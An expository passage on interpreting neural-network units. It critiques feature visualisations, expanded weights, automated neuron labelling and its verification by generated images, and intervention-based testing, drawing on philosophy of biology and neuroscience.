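Researchers who read weights can use pictures to supply that knowledge. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a trained network to a compiled program that has lost its original variable names. An engineer trying to understand such a program has to invent new names to keep track of what each variable holds. Voss and colleagues call feature visualisations "essentially automatic variable names for neurons".

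The basic diagram shows an earlier unit, a later unit and the grid of weights between them. A visualisation stands for each unit, and the colours of the grid show where the earlier unit excites or inhibits the later one. A reader can then see that a unit for one kind of pattern, when active at a certain position, excites a unit for another kind.

They also applied the technique to the weights. At each position in a car unit's grid, the incoming weights from all the earlier units form a direction, and they computed an image that activates it. The resulting grid of images showed windows above wheels. Each image shows what activates one position of the car unit's input, but the grid is also evidence about the wheel units, because it shows how a later unit uses their signals. A visualisation of one unit can therefore support a functional account of another.

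Voss and colleagues describe several ways that diagrams of weights can mislead. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, a single image cannot show them all. The researchers also usually draw only the largest weights, and they do not know how much of the computation depends on the many small ones.

Another problem arises when researchers want to skip a layer. They multiply the weights of adjacent layers together and ignore ReLU, which gives what Voss and colleagues call expanded weights. InceptionV1 has units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Let l be the amount of fine texture on the left and r the amount on the right. A simple boundary unit is

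B = max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l)

Suppose a boundary detector computes B = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l), where l and r measure fine texture on the left and right. If l is 1 and r is 0, then B is 1. Expanded weights ignore the ReLU, which reduces the sum to (l − r) + (r − l), and this is always zero. A reader of the expanded weights would conclude that fine texture has no effect on the unit, when in fact it excites the unit in some contexts and inhibits it in others. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector, and a perfect visualisation of every unit would not have corrected the reader's mistake.

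A wrong name for one unit also makes descriptions of later units wrong. If "wheel unit" should be "round-thing unit", every description of a later unit that mentions wheels has the same mistake. A programmer can find a misnamed variable by checking where the program sets and uses it. The corresponding check in a network is to trace the unit's weights and intervene on its activation.

### Whether the names have to be pictures

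A name for a unit has to identify it, which a number does just as well, and should tell the reader something about the unit's inputs or outputs. A picture can do this, but so can a phrase, a set of photographs or a graph of activations against the orientation of a drawn curve. For a language model, researchers use passages of text or lists of tokens. The regress therefore shows that functional accounts need facts about inputs or outputs, but it does not settle how researchers should present them.

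Pictures do have advantages over words. One is speed, since a computer can produce a visualisation for every unit without anyone inventing a name.

A picture can also show a pattern for which nobody has a word. For example, the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Researchers had not predicted these units before finding them. Someone using only existing labels might have called them edge detectors or texture detectors, and both names would have been misleading. The images let researchers see the common pattern first and name it afterwards.

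Automatic labelling methods can have trouble with such units. Ji and colleagues choose their labels from fixed lists, one with about 1,200 concepts and another with about 3,000 common words. A picture can show a pattern that is on neither list, but the method can only return the closest label.

Olah raises a related worry that defining a feature as a property of the input that people can articulate would exclude features that humans do not understand. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be decomposed, although he admits that this is vaguer. A visualisation of a feature that nobody understands may still include the pattern that matters, but the viewer has to notice that pattern and may instead notice an eye or a wheel because it is familiar.

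The advantage of pictures over words is also partly temporary. Once researchers had named and explained the "high-low frequency detector", they could use the phrase when writing about later units without showing the image again.

### Diagrams that explain

In biology, pictures are sometimes part of the explanation itself. In *Explanation in two dimensions*, the philosopher Perini (2005) analyses diagrams of the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many cell processes.

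The enzyme has three chemically identical parts, each in one of three states. A loose part picks up the ingredients of ATP, a tight part holds them so firmly that they combine into ATP, and an open part releases the ATP. All three parts change state together, which takes energy. The loose part becomes tight, the tight part becomes open and the open part becomes loose.

Biologists draw this mechanism as three touching arcs, with arrows from one stage to the next. Each arc stands for a part of the enzyme, its shape shows the part's state, and a chemical name in its hollow means the chemical is bound there. Perini argues that the diagram provides a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, because it shows how the enzyme's ability to make ATP depends on the abilities of its parts and the relations between them.

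Perini distinguishes diagrams like this from pictorial images such as electron micrographs. A diagram consists of separate symbols that each stand for something, and their arrangement stands for relations between those things. A micrograph cannot be divided into such symbols.

By this standard, a feature visualisation is a pictorial image, because no part of it stands for the unit, the later units or the weights between them. A weight diagram like those of Voss and colleagues is a diagram in Perini's sense, with visualisations as its symbols. The same image of a wheel can therefore replace an explanation when a researcher shows it alone, or be part of one when it marks a unit in a diagram of how the network recognises cars.

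Perini draws on Bechtel and Richardson, who showed that important explanations in biochemistry, such as Krebs's account of the citric acid cycle, depend on relations between components as well as on the components themselves. A gallery with one visualisation for each unit in a layer describes the components separately, like a list of the chemicals in the cycle that leaves out the reactions connecting them.

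A diagram with arrows can still be wrong. Perini observes that the symbols for the enzyme could equally depict a rival hypothesis in which all three parts are loose at one stage and tight at the next. Biologists use such diagrams to propose a mechanism, plan experiments, compare alternatives and present the accepted result. A diagram may look the same before and after the experiments that support it, so a reader can't tell from the diagram alone whether it is a guess or a finding.

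### Clear pictures and the feeling of understanding

Readers may nevertheless feel that they understand a unit after seeing a clear picture. Perini's account helps to explain why this feeling is unreliable. Some diagrams are indispensable in practice. A drawing makes the shape of the ATP enzyme obvious, whereas nobody could work it out from a list of its atoms' coordinates. But Perini argues that the drawing is explanatory because the arrangement it shows accounts for the enzyme's ability to bind the ingredients of ATP, not because it is easy to understand.

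A visualisation can be easy to understand without explaining what the network does. People can also easily feel that they have recognised a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for actual units. Clear, hand-picked visualisations gave Borowski and colleagues' participants no significant advantage, so a visualisation can look clear without being useful even for questions about what makes a unit fire.

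Comprehensibility still matters. A file with every weight of a network contains all the relations that a functional account could mention, yet few people would call it an explanation. Perini also accepts that a representation has no explanatory value if people cannot use it to grasp the relevant facts. An account has to be both intelligible and about the right thing. We can test whether we understand a unit by using the account to make a prediction, preferably about the effect of an intervention, and checking it.

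### Testing a description on generated images

Ji and colleagues build such a check into the labelling of units. Like Sharkey and colleagues, they object to treating hypotheses as conclusions. They point out that most labelling methods assume that every neuron has a well-defined function and that a label derived from its top images is correct. Their procedure, applied to a layer near the end of an image network, has three steps:

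1. Select. For each neuron, divide the activation at the 99th percentile by the median activation. Keep the neuron only if this ratio is above a threshold, which they set at 10, and collect its 20 top images.
2. Hypothesise. Crop each image to the region that activates the neuron most and group similar crops. For each group, use CLIP to choose the two best-matching labels from a list.
3. Verify. Use an image generator to make new images from each label, and count how many of them activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the original dataset does. This share is the activation rate.

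For one neuron in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the top images suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26 per cent for the beards and 98 per cent for the coat. The top images alone gave no reason to reject the first description.

The table compares the average activation rate with the rates for two earlier labelling methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW. Each network had learned to classify either objects, scenes or satellite images.

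| Method | Objects (ResNet-50) | Scenes (ResNet-18) | Satellite images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 50.2% | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 56.9% | 43.2% |
| Ji and colleagues | 86.3% | 84.4% | 75.5% |

From such figures, Ji and colleagues conclude that their labels activate the neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. Part of this advantage comes from averaging the rates once, discarding every label below that average, and then averaging the rest. If three labels have rates of 20, 60 and 100 per cent, discarding the 20 raises the average from 60 to 80, although no label has improved. Without this verification step, their method scored 72.9 per cent on ResNet-50, so verification accounts for 13.4 of the 28.4 points by which the full method beat CLIP-Dissect.

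Discarding bad labels is still useful, because no label is better than a false one. But the higher average score covers only the labels that were kept, and leaves out the neurons or patterns that have no label.

The activation rate can expose a label that is too broad or wrong, but not one that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the hypothetical pet unit. The generator may also add its own correlations, because an image of a curly coat will usually include the rest of the dog. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training data may influence the images.

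The selection step is also doubtful. It is meant partly to exclude redundant neurons that contribute nothing to the network's decisions, but its ratio uses only activations, so it cannot show what a neuron contributes. Take the earlier units u, whose activation rises evenly from 0 to 1, and v, which is inactive on nine tenths of its inputs. For u, the ratio is 0.99/0.5, or about 2, so the procedure would drop it. For v, the median is zero and the ratio has no upper limit, so the procedure would keep it. Yet later units might rely on every value of u and make no use of v. The procedure could therefore remove graded units like those in the shading network.

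Ji and colleagues call their test an intervention, and it does intervene on the input. They also present it as following neuroscience, where they describe the last step as verifying a neuron's causal role in behaviour. Generating images cannot verify that role, because it shows only whether the neuron fires. A brief additional experiment comes closer. Ablating a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes mainly lowered the network's accuracy on cats and their relatives. This result connects the neuron's label with the network's output, and repeating the experiment for every label would have been more informative.

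### From a tested description to a role

Hu and colleagues set out what further inferences a researcher has to justify. Their starting point is that every result depends partly on how it was measured. They cite Geirhos and colleagues' experiments as evidence that visualisations can show compelling structure only weakly tied to the computation. They then separate several questions that a single picture can seem to answer at once:

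- Is this unit the right thing to explain?
- Does the network use the information the unit carries?
- What does the unit do with that information?
- How does its role depend on the roles of other units?
- What stays the same in other conditions or other networks?

An ablation can show only how a unit is used, and may not show even that clearly. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the song immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along, so its immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. In language models, ablating some attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) can instead understate their normal contribution, because later components partly compensate.

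Their remedy is to state what operation a component performs and work out what should change after an intervention, where it should change, and what should stay the same. For the wheel unit, the picture might suggest the hypothesis that the unit excites the car unit when wheels are low in view. Several predictions follow:

- Ablating the wheel unit should lower the car unit's activation on photographs of cars with visible wheels.
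- It should make little difference to photographs of cars whose wheels are hidden.
- Raising the wheel unit's activation at the bottom of the car unit's field of view should excite the car unit more than raising it at the top.
- The activations of window units in the same layer should not change.

The functional hypothesis predicts that the car unit will respond differently to wheels at the top and the bottom, which a label such as "wheel detector" does not predict. If the unit responded equally to both, the researcher would have to give up the hypothesis, even though the visualisation would look the same.

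The activity of individual units can also fail to show how their roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in neurons in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might have maintained this activity alone, the two might have backed each other up, or each might have needed the other. Recordings of what the neurons responded to would have fit all three arrangements. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the end of the wait. The results suggested that either half could maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

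A researcher who visualises one neuron assumes that the neuron is a sensible thing to explain. Treating the picture as a hypothesis also means being willing to give up that assumption. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded the neurons selective for the details of a task and could still read those details from the rest of the population. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different latents but recover much the same subspaces, the sets of directions that groups of latents span. If a network's information about wheels lay in such a subspace, a researcher would have to explain the whole subspace, even if the visualisation of one latent in it looked like a wheel.
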